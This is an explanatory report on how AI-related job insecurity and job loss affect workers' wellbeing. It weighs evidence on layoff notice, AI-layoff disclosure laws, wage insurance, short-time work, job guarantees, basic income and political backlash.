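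The lack of a date also makes the risk in any one year smaller. A worker who thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will take the job within five years faces a risk of about 13% a year. On Green's estimates, a man with average prospects would have to live with that risk for about eight years to lose as much life satisfaction as in one year of unemployment. The Dutch panel is consistent with this, since only high risks did measurable harm there. Burchell's view therefore holds only if workers suffer much more from the uncertainty than their own estimate of the odds would suggest.

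Worry about AI might differ from other job insecurity because the threat keeps changing. Workers who survive a merger can usually tell when it is over, but those who learn that this year's AI can't do their job still don't know whether next year's can. Even researchers struggle to say which jobs AI can do. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Yin and colleagues, who applied the 2023 scoring rules with three newer models as judges and got average exposure levels that differed 3.6-fold.

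Two of the more comforting findings about insecurity are weaker when the threat keeps changing. Mikucka and colleagues found that each further year of worry adds less lasting harm, but a worker may find it harder to get used to a danger that grows with every new model. Some people also feel relief when they learn the worst, but only if somebody is able to tell them. Both points support Burchell's position and strengthen the case for counting everyone who worries, because a threat that never ends keeps that group large.

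On the other hand, a slow threat gives people time to act, which Burgard and colleagues thought insecure workers couldn't easily do. A quarter of American workers have considered changing industry because of AI, according to CNBC and SurveyMonkey (2026). In Japan, fear of AI made younger and older workers keener to leave their jobs, but middle-aged workers tended to stay. Yamada and colleagues think that workers who cling to their jobs may doubt that a new employer would be any safer. Anyone who retrains has to guess which work AI will still be unable to do in five years.

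### When AI improves the job

Most earlier threats to jobs also made work worse for the people who stayed, but AI can make a job more interesting and better paid while threatening to end it. In Dixon's survey, about 9% of workers said they had won a promotion or advancement related to AI since 2023, and 6% had found a kind of job that didn't exist before AI. Another 3% reported losing a job, but the survey included no jobless people, which biases the comparison towards gains.

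These gains may not reach the workers who need them most. In *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (2026), Jones found that employees who use AI report working faster and more creatively, but were more likely to have good jobs in the first place. Too much AI may also undo the benefit. Bryson and colleagues cite Chiong and Xie's analysis of millions of employee reviews, in which job satisfaction improved most in moderately exposed occupations. They also cite a Chinese study in which satisfaction rose with AI up to a point and then fell, especially among less-skilled workers, as fear of losing jobs and skills outweighed the benefits.

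Where workers do benefit from working with AI, estimates from the older studies will overstate the harm of AI-related insecurity, because they include the misery of working for a shrinking employer. This counts against Burchell's view and the large estimates of the total harm from worry. It has little effect on the estimated harm of job loss, since workers replaced by AI get none of that benefit.

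## Warning workers earlier

A slow threat leaves time to warn people, and the four views differ more over warnings than over any other policy. Someone who thinks job loss does the most harm will want long notice, because workers who find a new job before the old one ends avoid unemployment. Someone who thinks prolonged insecurity does the most harm will worry that a longer warning means a longer period of dread. If prospects matter most, the value of notice depends on the jobs it gives people time to find. Anyone adding up everybody's losses has to include the fear a warning causes among people who would have kept their jobs anyway.

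### Notice in the United States, Britain and Sweden

The main American rule on layoff notice is the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988. It requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a layoff that affects 50 or more workers at one site, according to *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* by SHRM, an association for human-resources managers. Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues (2024), in *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency*, rank this among the least generous rules in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

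Some states go further. New York and New Jersey require 90 days' notice, and New York also covers employers with only 50 staff and layoffs of 25 workers or a third of a site. California keeps to 60 days. Its law applies when an employer lays off at least 50 people within 30 days at a site that has employed 75 or more, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). A company that cut 40 jobs every other month would never reach that threshold, and employers who introduce AI one team at a time could easily cut jobs at that pace.

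Miele notes that British employers, who must give up to 12 weeks' notice, can instead end a job at once by paying wages for the notice period. This protects the worker's income for a few weeks but removes the chance to look for work while still employed.

Swedish law gives one month's notice to people with less than two years' service and six months to those with at least ten. An employer planning to lay off five or more people at a site within three months must first report the number to the public employment service. The employer then negotiates with the unions over who will go, normally starting with the newest staff in each type of job. Employers can also pay severance in place of notice if the worker agrees.

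### What longer notice did in Sweden

Many Swedish white-collar agreements give an extra six months' notice to workers over 55 with ten years' service. Someone given notice just after turning 55 may therefore get far more time than a similar colleague a few months younger. Cederlöf and colleagues used this age limit to study white-collar workers aged 52 to 58 who received notice from private employers between 2005 and 2016.

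The data didn't show which agreement covered each person, and some employers paid severance instead. On average, being over 55 lengthened notice by 2.6 months, from about 6.7, and raised severance by about half a month's wage. The over-55s stayed 1.3 months longer with their old employer and spent nearly 1.3 months less out of work, so they started their next jobs no later than the others. Their new jobs also paid better. Workers just over 55 took a 6.1% pay cut when they moved, compared with 9.3% for those just under.

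The researchers separated the effect of notice from that of severance by using the fact that younger workers got larger severance when many of the colleagues leaving with them were over 55. Each extra month of notice cut time without work by 0.6 months over two years and raised the first new wage by 1.7%. Severance worth about a month's salary had no measurable effect on wages and lengthened time out of work by 1.5 months. One reason may be that looking for work is more effective while still employed, which the researchers estimate makes it at least 12% more effective.

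Employers bear a cost because a worker's productivity falls by about a third after notice. The researchers still find that longer notice increases total production by about 30% of a month's pay per worker.

This is good evidence that notice shortens unemployment, but the gains in pay don't last. Two years later, both age groups earned the same, about a quarter less than before. If lower lifetime earnings explain many of the extra deaths after mass layoffs, longer notice alone won't prevent them. The over-55s also seemed less likely to change occupation or industry, although that estimate is imprecise. If notice works partly by helping people find a similar job elsewhere, it will do less for workers whose whole occupation is shrinking because of AI.

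### Two months' notice or six

Suppose an employer will close a department of 100 people in six months. It can announce this now or wait four months. The Swedish records contain nothing about wellbeing, so the calculation below combines them with Miele's British estimates. It rests on these assumptions:

- Before notice, nobody in the department is more distressed than usual. Notice raises the share in severe distress by 11 percentage points, as it rose among Britons who expected redundancy, and it stays that high until they leave.
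- Half of the extra notice becomes extra time in the old job, as in Sweden, because people leave when they find something better. Four more months of notice therefore add two months of waiting.
- With two months' notice, half the workers move straight to another job, as in Miele's sample. Each extra month adds 2.9 points to that share. In Sweden, the share rose from 56.6% to 64.1% with 2.6 months more notice (and somewhat larger severance). Four more months add about 11.5 points.
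- Switching in time makes severe distress 8 points less likely than it would be after unemployment, and the benefit lasts a year.
- Swedish office workers in their fifties, who already had more than six months' notice, are a fair guide to people who have two.

The unit is the worker-month, one worker in severe distress for one month. The longer wait adds 100 × 0.11 × 2 = 22 worker-months, and the extra people who switch avoid 11.5 × 0.08 × 12 = 11. The table also shows what happens if two of the assumptions change.

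| Effect of six months' notice instead of two, per 100 workers | Worker-months of severe distress |
|---|---|
| Longer wait, notice raises severe distress by 11 points | +22 |
| Longer wait, notice raises severe distress by 3 points | +6 |
| More people switch in time, benefit lasts one year | −11 |
| More people switch in time, benefit lasts two years | −22 |

Under the starting assumptions, the longer notice does more harm than good. The harm and benefit would be equal if the benefit of switching lasted two years at full strength. Miele found that some of the benefit lasted into a second year, but it was smaller.

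The weakest assumption is that everyone is calm until the announcement. Staff in a failing department usually hear rumours, and 43% of workers in Miele's study already thought they would probably lose their jobs. People who are already afraid lose less by getting the news early. The table's 3-point figure is the average rise in severe distress among all workers in Miele's sample who faced redundancy, whether or not they expected it. Longer notice clearly helps at that level, and its net benefit falls to zero at about 5.5 points.

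The result is more favourable for life satisfaction. Four more months of notice mean about 2.4 fewer months without work. Clark and colleagues found that unemployed German men lost roughly one point of life satisfaction a year, so the longer notice prevents a loss of 0.2 points per worker. In the year before unemployment, those men were 0.27 points below normal, so two more months of waiting would lower life satisfaction by less than 0.05 points. Even if a formal notice lowered it by three times that amount, the longer period would still be better.

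Both results depend on jobs being available. Miele's data cover 2010 to 2019, when the British employment rate rose from 70.5% to 76.2%. Workers were less likely to switch in time when their industry had few vacancies. If earlier warning doesn't lead more workers to switch, it only lengthens their wait.

### Notices, company reports and forecasts

Workers who receive a dated notice know that their job will end and when. Colleagues who receive no notice get some reassurance, at least until the next round of cuts. A company's report of AI-related cuts can inform governments and people choosing a career, but workers cannot tell from it whether their own jobs are safe. A general forecast that an occupation will shrink does not identify who will lose their job or when, and it may cause uncertainty among people who were not worried before.

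Swedish employers must report the size of a layoff before they have chosen who will go, and the list of names follows about 2.5 months later on average. In the Swedish labour force survey, about 10% of employees are normally looking for work. Among workers who were going to receive notice, the share rose after the employer's report, then jumped to about 30% when their own notice came. Colleagues who will keep their jobs also spend those weeks not knowing whether they will. If their worry is counted too, shortening the gap between the announcement and the names may matter as much as lengthening the notice. Procter & Gamble's plan to cut its product-supply workforce by 2030 leaves a gap of up to four years.

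Forecasts reach far more people. Suppose a forecast raises a man's perceived yearly risk of job loss from 10% to 15%. Green's Australian estimates imply that a man with average prospects loses about 0.017 points of life satisfaction for each year he believes it. Unemployment would lower his life satisfaction by about 0.35 points compared with a safe job. To offset each year of worry, the forecast would therefore have to save about one in twenty of the men who believe it from a year of unemployment, which is a high bar for a prediction that may be wrong. Students and people changing careers are a better audience, because they have no job in the occupation to lose and can still choose another occupation.

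### Disclosing layoffs caused by AI

Most of the new American rules concern company reports. Giella (2026) describes several as they stood on 3 December 2026 in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. The table adds a New York bill that she doesn't cover.

| Measure | What employers must disclose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff filings | Whether technology or automation contributed | In force since March 2025 |
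| Connecticut layoff notices | Whether the layoffs are related to AI or other technology | In force since 1 October 2026 |
| California's SB 951 | Which jobs and tasks AI will replace | Signed 30 September 2026, takes effect July 2027 |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Jobs lost or created, hours changed and posts left unfilled because of AI, every year | Passed by the legislature in June 2026, unsigned in late August |
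| US AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Layoffs, hiring, unfilled posts and retraining linked to AI | Before Congress |

In a little over a year, more than 160 companies filed notices in New York and none blamed AI or automation, according to National Law Review. Yet employers across the country have blamed AI for about a fifth of the cuts they announced this year. Companies may be willing to name AI to investors but not to a regulator, or AI may have played little part in the New York layoffs. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that the state's checkbox will mean little until the state explains clearly what counts.

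The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) describes a broader approach, in which publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would report every year, including on posts they chose not to refill because of AI. Layoff notices miss those posts, which may account for much of AI's effect on young people looking for a first job. The federal bill would also cover unfilled posts, at first for public companies and federal agencies, according to National Law Review's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced it in November 2025, and House members introduced their own version in June 2026. The Senate bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, though members could reintroduce it.

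California's law does the most for workers. If AI causes a mass layoff in whole or substantial part, the notice must carry the heading "This notice is for a technology displacement" and list the occupations affected, the tasks the employer will automate and the type of AI. Unlike an ordinary notice, this gives workers whose invoice processing will be automated a reason to look for a different kind of work. But it may also make a new job seem harder to find, and in the German and Australian studies, poor job prospects were what hurt unemployed people most.

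The law keeps the 60-day notice period, thresholds and penalties the same, as Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* confirms. One earlier draft in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) would have required 90 days' notice and given displaced workers first bid on other jobs at larger employers. Another would have made employers notify the state when AI led them to stop hiring for an occupation. Lawmakers replaced that requirement with a state report on AI and hiring, due by January 2028. By the Swedish estimates, the extra 30 days' notice would have spared each worker about half a month without work.

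### Promises not to cut jobs

Employers can also promise that nobody will lose a job to AI. If workers believe the promise, it ends their worry without anyone losing a job, so it should appeal most to people who think insecurity does the most harm, whether per person or in total. Strong guarantees seem to protect people. For example, the life satisfaction of West German civil servants held up when regional unemployment rose.

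A company's promise is weaker, because a merger, a new owner or a bad year can end it. Staff fared badly when a merger at Burchell's InsureCo and a planned sale of the British Property Services Agency threatened jobs that had seemed fairly safe. Neither employer broke a formal promise, though, so these cases are only a rough guide to what happens when an employer does.

A broken promise may also leave people less prepared. On Green's estimates, removing a 10% yearly risk of job loss is worth about 0.03 points of life satisfaction a year to a man with average prospects. Suppose he trusts the promise, stops looking at other jobs and then spends three months longer out of work when the employer breaks it. He loses nearly 0.09 points from those extra months, which cancels the gain from about two and a half years of reassurance. He may also disbelieve the next promise, even if it is true.

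A limited promise is easier to keep. An employer could rule out AI-related cuts for two years and, after that, guarantee six months' notice to each worker it plans to cut. Staff would still not know what happens in the third year, but they could count on six months to prepare.

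## Guaranteeing incomes and jobs

Governments can make promises that last longer than an employer's, such as an income after dismissal, a top-up to lower pay, or a job for anyone who can't find one. Most of these policies pay only people who have lost work, but knowing about them may also make people who still have jobs less afraid of losing them.

### What insurance is worth before anyone claims

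Economists usually value unemployment insurance by measuring how much households cut their spending when someone loses a job. American households cut their spending on food by 7–10%, and an extra dollar would have helped more where the cut was deeper. Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, argues that this method misses part of the insurance's value because people anticipate the loss and cut back beforehand.

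He used a survey in which older American workers estimated the percentage chance that they would lose their job in the next 12 months. The average estimate was 15.7%, but only 3.1% lost their job. Still, among people with similar jobs, pay and length of service, each extra 10 points in the estimate was associated with a risk of job loss about 0.8 percentage points higher.

Families also acted on their fears. When workers put the risk of losing their job above 50%, their spouses were 2 percentage points more likely to have started working than when they put it at zero. That is a large difference, since only 3.9% of spouses started work between one interview and the next. The link was just as strong when the worker kept the job. In a second survey, households whose main earner would be unemployed a year later had already cut food spending by 2.7%, although their income had not fallen.

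Hendren explains this with a standard rule for saving. A household that plans ahead balances its spending so that:

value of a dollar now = *p* × value of a dollar if unemployed + (1 − *p*) × value of a dollar if still employed

Here *p* is the chance of losing the job. If the household had full insurance, a dollar would be worth the same whether or not the job was lost, and a rise in *p* would change nothing. If a dollar is worth more in unemployment, a rise in *p* makes it sensible to spend less and earn more now. The spending cuts families make before any job loss therefore suggest that they have too little insurance.

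To work out how much more insurance is worth, he divides each fall in spending by the share of the news about the job loss that arrived in that year:

markup ≈ risk aversion × fall in spending ÷ share of the news

The markup is how far above the break-even price a worker would pay for insurance. Risk aversion measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people spend more, and Hendren uses 2 as an example. About 80% of the news arrives in the last year before unemployment. Dividing the 7–10% fall in spending by that share gives 8–13%, and multiplying by 2 gives a markup of 16–26%. Only about 10% of the news arrives in the year before that, when spending falls by 2.7%, which gives a markup of around 60%. This higher figure is less precise because dividing by 10% magnifies any error, and sampling error in the 2.7% alone would allow a markup anywhere between about 16% and 92%.

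Even a 60% markup is too low to sustain a private market for unemployment insurance. The people most eager to buy would be those who already suspected they were about to lose their jobs, so insurers would have to charge at least 70% above the break-even price for a worker of average risk, and probably more than 300%. PayCheck Guardian began selling such policies in 2008 and stopped in 2009. Governments avoid this problem by making everyone pay in.

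Hendren measured spending and work, not wellbeing, so his results don't show that better benefits would make anyone less anxious. They do show that the threat of job loss leaves families worse off even if the loss never happens, which supports counting everyone who worries about it.

### Does a safety net calm people who still have jobs?

*Employment insecurity and life satisfaction* (Carr and Chung, 2014) compared the life satisfaction of insecure workers with that of other workers, using a 2010 survey of 14,525 workers in 22 European countries. It counted workers as insecure only if they said it was "not at all true" that their job was secure and also thought a similar job would be very hard to find. About 8% met both conditions. On average, their life satisfaction was 0.20 points lower than other workers', after adjusting for income, health and other differences.

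The gap was smaller in countries that spent more on benefits or on active labour-market programmes, such as training, job-search help and subsidised jobs. It almost disappeared in Denmark, Austria and Belgium but was much wider in Spain, Portugal and Greece. The gap was also smaller where long-term unemployed people received higher benefits, but the level and duration of short-term benefits made no clear difference. This may mean that insecure workers worry more about never finding another job than about the first few months without one.

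Carr and Chung divided each country's spending by its unemployment rate, because spending rises automatically when more people are out of work. This weakens the comparison, because it makes a country in a deep slump, as Spain was in 2010, look less generous. Insecure Spaniards may have been unhappier because there were few jobs rather than because benefits were low. The survey also questioned each person only once, and Carr and Chung call their findings preliminary.

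Benefits also help people who have lost their jobs. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans. Americans with savings coped better than those without, but savings made no difference in Europe, presumably because government support already provided similar protection. Within the United States, unemployment harmed health less and raised suicide risk less in states with more generous benefits.

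But a generous system doesn't remove the harm of job loss. Insecurity barely lowered life satisfaction in Denmark, yet Danish men whose plants closed still had a much higher death rate at first. Generous benefits can also keep people out of work for longer, a risk Carr and Chung mention, and severance pay did so in Sweden.

The protection was strongest for manual workers, temporary staff and people in manufacturing. High long-term benefits helped workers under 30 less, perhaps because they had not paid contributions for long enough to qualify. If AI leads employers to hire fewer young people, those looking for a first job may not qualify either, because they have not lost a job.

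### Topping up a lower wage

Wage insurance pays people who have lost a job and taken a worse-paid one. The United States offered it to workers over 50 under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for people who lost work because of foreign competition. It covered half the gap between the old wage and the new one for up to two years, so someone who went from $50,000 a year to $40,000 received $5,000 a year. Total payments were capped at $10,000, which someone who went from $50,000 to $30,000 would have reached in one year. Nobody earning more than $50,000 in the new job could claim.

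The payment gives people a reason to go back to work sooner. A $40,000 job is worth $45,000 with the top-up, so a jobseeker may accept an offer they would otherwise turn down. They may also look harder, because every offer is worth more. The two-year payment period started when they found work or when their unemployment benefits ran out, whichever came first, which added some urgency.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used official records for 76,500 workers to compare people just old enough to qualify for wage insurance with people slightly too young. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To allow for this, the researchers made the same age comparison among workers who could not claim wage insurance at any age because the government had refused to link their employers' layoffs to trade.

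Qualifying for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the next two years. The difference disappeared after four years, but by then people who qualified had earned over $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments, and had spent nearly four months less out of work. The extra taxes and the savings on unemployment benefits came to more than the programme paid out. A much larger programme might do less well, since some of the people it helped would take jobs that others would have got.

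People who qualified for wage insurance were no more likely to change industry, and their new jobs were no better, which is disappointing for anyone who hopes the insurance will move people out of shrinking occupations. Their wages were no lower, though, even with a top-up that made low offers easier to accept. Hyman and colleagues think this is because employers offer less to people who have been out of work for longer, so finding a job quickly made up for being less choosy.

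They did not measure wellbeing, but the older studies give a rough idea of the gain. Unemployed German men lost about one point of life satisfaction a year, so someone who loses a job would gain about 0.3 points from spending four fewer months out of work. If 3 workers in 100 lose their jobs each year, as in Hendren's survey, the total gain is about 1 point a year for every 100 workers.

Wage insurance could do as much for the other 97 if it made them more confident about their prospects. On Green's Australian estimates, a man who sees a 10% risk of losing his job gains about 0.01 points of life satisfaction a year if he thinks his chance of finding an equally good one is 6 percentage points higher. Across 100 workers, that also adds up to about 1 point. Nobody has tested whether wage insurance changes people's expectations that much, and it can't if they don't know about it. Only about 30,000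 people received payments between 2009 and 2021.

How the government pays the money may also matter. Hetschko, Schöb and Wolf (2020), in *Income Support, Employment Transitions and Well-Being*, followed Germans on low pay whose households received welfare benefits on top of their wages. People became more satisfied with life when they left unemployment for such a job, and more satisfied again when they moved to a job without the benefit, even after adjusting for changes in income. The researchers attribute the second gain to people's wish to live by their own efforts, since receiving welfare reminds them that they don't. Households that leave welfare also escape its limits on savings, which may explain part of the gain. Wage insurance might feel more earned, because it depends on a worker's past wage rather than the household's poverty.

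### Shorter hours instead of redundancies

Under a short-time work scheme, an employer cuts everyone's hours instead of dismissing some of them, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. Germany normally pays 60% of lost take-home pay, or 67% to parents. If a worker without children usually takes home €2,000 a month and their hours are halved, they get €1,000 from the employer and €600 from the state.

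Short-time work prevents the harm of unemployment as long as the job survives, but it leaves people wondering whether it will. The German Job Search Panel was running when the pandemic began, and *Das „German Job Search Panel“* reports that the pandemic lowered life satisfaction only slightly and briefly but did more damage to mental health, particularly among people on short-time work. The second wave did less harm than the first. The greater damage among people on short-time work fits the idea that the scheme makes people anxious, but it's weak evidence, because lockdowns hit the industries that used the scheme most. It also doesn't show how the same people would have felt if their employers had dismissed them.

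The German mental-health figures from Mikucka and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Suppose an employer with 100 workers needs 20% less labour for a year. It can dismiss 20 people, who stay unemployed all year and lose 4.62 points each, or it can put everyone on short hours, which leaves all 100 worried and costs them 1.92 points each. The result depends on how many of the 80 remaining workers would worry after the dismissals:

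| Choice | Total loss of mental health, in points |
|---|---|
| Short-time work, everyone worried | 192 |
| 20 dismissals, all 80 remaining workers worried | 246 |
| 20 dismissals, half of the remaining workers worried | 169 |
| 20 dismissals, no remaining workers worried | 92 |

Short-time work does less harm than layoffs only if at least two-thirds of the remaining workers would have stayed worried after the layoffs. After a single round of cuts in a recession, perhaps most would stop worrying. With AI they might not, because the next model could threaten their jobs again. The two-thirds threshold leaves out lost earnings and early deaths, and counting either would favour short-time work.

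Short-time work suits a temporary slump better than a permanent change. If AI has taken over a fifth of the work, that work won't come back when the scheme ends, so the scheme will have postponed the redundancies. The delay may still be useful, since Swedish workers with longer notice found better-paid jobs while they were still employed. Workers on short-time schedules also have free hours to train or look for work, though an employer who hopes to keep them has little reason to encourage it.

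### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

Marienthal, the site of Marie Jahoda's study in the 1930s, is now part of the Austrian municipality of Gramatneusiedl. From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service there offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. After about eight weeks of training, some people found subsidised or ordinary jobs with private employers. Most of the others worked for a new social enterprise, doing work such as gardening, carpentry and childcare. Nobody lost benefits for refusing a job.

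Kasy and Lehner helped to design the scheme as an experiment, which they report in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025). They sorted the first 62 participants into 31 pairs of similar people and chose one from each pair at random to start four months earlier than the other. They surveyed both groups in February 2021, when the first had begun work and the second was still in training. The table gives the average scores, on scales from 0 to 1 where higher is better.

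| Outcome | Already started | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of work (money, routine, activity, contact, purpose, recognition) | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Wellbeing | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Freedom from anxiety symptoms | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Freedom from depression symptoms | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Social status | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The first result is solid, and average monthly income also rose from €888 to €1,280. The gain in wellbeing is large but less certain. Kasy and Lehner tested only whether the programme helped, and the result would fall just short of statistical significance in the usual two-sided test, which also checks for harm. The differences in anxiety, depression and status could easily be due to chance, because only about 20 people in each group answered these questions.

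These figures may understate the full effect because the people still waiting knew that a job was coming. Their wellbeing and sense of status seemed somewhat higher than those of similar unemployed people in other towns, the reverse of the anticipation effect before a job loss. The comparisons with other towns also suggest that the gains lasted, but they are less reliable than the experiment because fewer than a third of the people in those towns answered in the second year.

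Long-term unemployment in the municipality almost disappeared. Kasy and Lehner found that people who had recently lost their jobs left unemployment faster than similar people elsewhere, rather than stopping their search to wait for a guaranteed job. The scheme initially raised the employment service's spending by 28%, but participants' incomes rose by as much as the extra cost. The European Commission later provided €23 million for more pilots, according to WU Vienna, an Austrian university.

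A job guarantee reassures people who fear that they will never work again. It does much less for a well-paid office worker who fears losing their job to AI, because the scheme's jobs paid the minimum agreed for each occupation, around €1,500 a month, while the average wage in the municipality was €3,308. The scheme also created fewer than 50 jobs at the social enterprise, and finding useful work for thousands of displaced accountants or translators would be much harder.

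Chan and colleagues describe evidence that public jobs can have lasting effects. The Civilian Conservation Corps, which gave young American men outdoor work in the Great Depression, lengthened their lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6%, although they earned no more at first. Sullivan and von Wachter estimate that being laid off at 40 shortened a Pennsylvanian worker's life by about as much. But young men who had never had a steady job may have had more to gain from such a program than older workers who have lost a good one.

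### Income without work

In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month. They did not have to look for work and kept the money if they found a job. The sum was about the same as the basic unemployment benefit, so people who stayed out of work gained certainty and were spared paperwork but got little or no extra money. In a survey at the end of the trial, they rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 among similar unemployed people on ordinary benefits. They also reported less mental strain and more confidence in their future, but worked only about six days more over a year.

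Half a point is a large gain, about half of what unemployed German men lost. But fewer than a third of recipients and only a fifth of the comparison group answered the survey, and recipients who were happy with the payment may have been the most willing to answer. The trial also included only people who had already lost their jobs, so it can't show whether an unconditional income would calm people who fear losing theirs.

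Chan and colleagues conclude that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, would be valuable but far from sufficient. They argue that it can't replace the routine, status and purpose that people get from a job, or remove the stigma of not having one. They also cite studies in which 85–89% of American and Swedish lottery winners kept working, often using some of the money to take time off.

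Lottery winners often still want to work even when they have enough money, but this doesn't show how much an income would help people who can't find a job. Chan and colleagues excluded studies of basic income, partly because few of the participants fitted their definition of people who don't work or don't need to, so their verdict on basic income is less direct than it sounds. Evidence on the importance of money is mixed. What Works Wellbeing states that lost wages explain only a small part of the mental harm of unemployment, while an Australian study cited by Chan and colleagues found that financial strain was the best predictor of how unemployed people felt.

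People who retire voluntarily are usually satisfied with life, but the 20–30% of retirees who feel forced to retire fare much worse, even after accounting for differences in health and income. An employer that has to cut jobs could therefore do less harm by asking for volunteers first. Volunteer work may also replace some of what a job provided. Among older adults, as little as an hour of it a week is associated with better health and wellbeing.

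They also warn about depending on the state. Governments in the Gulf long provided secure public jobs and subsidies, then cut the subsidies after oil prices fell, and often restricted protest when people objected. People who live on a guaranteed income can't be fired from it by an employer, but they may worry that the next election or budget will reduce it. American wage insurance ended in 2022 with the rest of Trade Adjustment Assistance, although it had paid for itself.

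### Payments that start automatically

A government can also write extra support into law in advance, so that payments begin when unemployment passes a set level. American states already extend unemployment benefits this way, normally by up to 13 weeks, when claims are high and rising. If Hendren is right that families start cutting their spending before a job loss, such a promise has some value as soon as people believe it. Emergency help that politicians might not approve is worth much less to someone worried now. Chan and colleagues also call for support to arrive quickly, because the harm of job loss starts immediately.

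The difficulty with AI is choosing what should trigger the payments. The national unemployment rate is easy to measure but can barely change when a single occupation collapses. If half the people in an occupation that employs 2% of workers lost their jobs and found nothing else, national unemployment would rise by only one percentage point, which would not trigger payments under a rule that requires a two-point rise.

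If a rule paid only for jobs lost to AI, someone would have to decide whether AI caused each loss. Trade Adjustment Assistance had the same problem with imports. Its investigators could demand confidential company records but still needed a lot of judgement to separate the effects of imports from those of automation. They approved only about 61% of petitions over the life of the programme. New York's layoff notices suggest that judging AI's role would be at least as hard.

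A simpler policy would pay everyone who loses a job in an occupation where employment has fallen sharply, whatever the reason. This would include some people who lost work for ordinary reasons, but they need the money too. It would still miss young people whom employers never hired, unless it also covered new jobseekers.

### The policies compared

The table sets each policy against the four answers. It assumes that workers know about the policy and trust it to last.

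| Policy | If prolonged insecurity does more harm | If job loss does more harm | If prospects matter most | If everyone's losses count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits | Ease the fear of poverty but not the doubt about the job | Replace some pay, but not status or routine | Help little without training or job-search support | Strong case, since they may reassure people who never claim |
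| Wage insurance | Softens the feared pay cut | Strong case, with about four months less out of work | Makes a worse-paid job easier to accept, but doesn't create better ones | Strong case if it makes people in work more confident |
| Short-time work | Weak case, because it can prolong the wait | Strong case while the job survives | Weak case if the whole occupation is shrinking | Depends on whether dismissals would calm the remaining staff |
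| Job guarantee | Helps mainly low-paid workers, who would lose least pay | Strong case for people out of work for a long time | Strong case, because some job is always available | Few people use it, but many could feel safer |
| Unconditional income | Eases the fear of poverty, untested among people in work | Raised life satisfaction in Finland, but doesn't replace the job | Weak case, because it doesn't make work easier to find | Reaches everyone, at a high cost |
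| Automatic extra support | Useful if workers can see in advance that it covers them | Strong case if it starts quickly | Useful if it pays for retraining as well as benefits | Cheap until jobs disappear, but easy to set off too late |

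## Insecurity, job loss and forecasts of a backlash against AI

Benefits and job guarantees may also affect how a country reacts to AI politically. A backlash is political opposition to AI, or to the people voters blame for it, through votes, protests or support for restrictive laws. If people turn against AI only when they lose their jobs, forecasters should look to the unemployment rate, which is still low in the United States. But if the fear of losing a job is enough, pressure for a backlash is already building, since Gallup's polls show American workers growing more worried.

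### Keeping a threatened job

Kurer (2020), in *The Declining Middle*, tried to separate the political effects of fearing decline from those of experiencing it. He studied routine workers, such as clerks and machine operators, who make up 25–30% of the workforce in rich democracies. Automation threatens most of these jobs, but they tend to disappear slowly, as people retire and employers don't replace them. Many workers therefore keep a routine job for years while their occupation shrinks. Others move to different work or become unemployed.

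Kurer followed such workers in German, Swiss and British household panels. People who leave routine jobs differ from those who stay, so he used a marginal structural model, which weights people by how unusual their path was given their history. If young graduates rarely stay in routine work, the few who do count for more, to represent similar people who left. Weighting makes the groups look alike in everything the panels recorded, but not in unrecorded traits such as ambition.

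Kurer found that fear of social decline raised support for conservative and especially right-wing populist parties, while unemployment and hardship did not. Losing a job instead prompted more economic demands. In an earlier conference abstract, he reports that support for these parties "withers" once voters leave routine work, whether they end up better or worse off.

Kurer's study is the best evidence that threatened workers react differently from displaced ones, and it fits the view that prolonged insecurity matters most. But its panel analysis groups people by what happened to their jobs, not by how worried they were. Kurer attributes the shift to the right among those who stayed in their jobs to fear, but resentment at seeing other groups get ahead would produce much the same pattern. He sees the two as closely related, since his account is as much about social status as pay.

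Häusermann (2019), in *Dualization and electoral realignment*, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at who votes. Unemployment and temporary or part-time work are most common among service workers, who mostly don't vote. Skilled and routine manufacturing workers, who traditionally had the safest jobs, drive the rise of right-wing populist parties. On this account, the people AI hurts most may be the least likely to vote.

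### Robots and the radical right

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, measured people's exposure to robots in Western Europe by multiplying three estimates: how likely a person would have been to work in each occupation before robots spread, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the person's country was adopting robots that year. People with higher exposure were more likely to support the radical right, after the researchers adjusted for hostility to immigrants, status threat, cultural traditionalism and globalisation.

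The study scores people by the job they would probably have had. Their current job would be a poor guide to how much robots have affected them, because robots may already have pushed them out of the most automatable jobs. But a man with a vocational qualification in a car-making region gets the same score whether he works on the assembly line, drives a taxi or has no job, so the study can't show whether threatened or displaced workers react more strongly.

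An earlier version, *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), used the pace of robot adoption in other countries as an instrument, to make it less likely that a country's own politics or economic troubles explained the result. Exposure to robots also lowered people's wellbeing, their satisfaction with democracy and their sense that they could influence politics. That last effect could lead people to abstain as easily as to protest.

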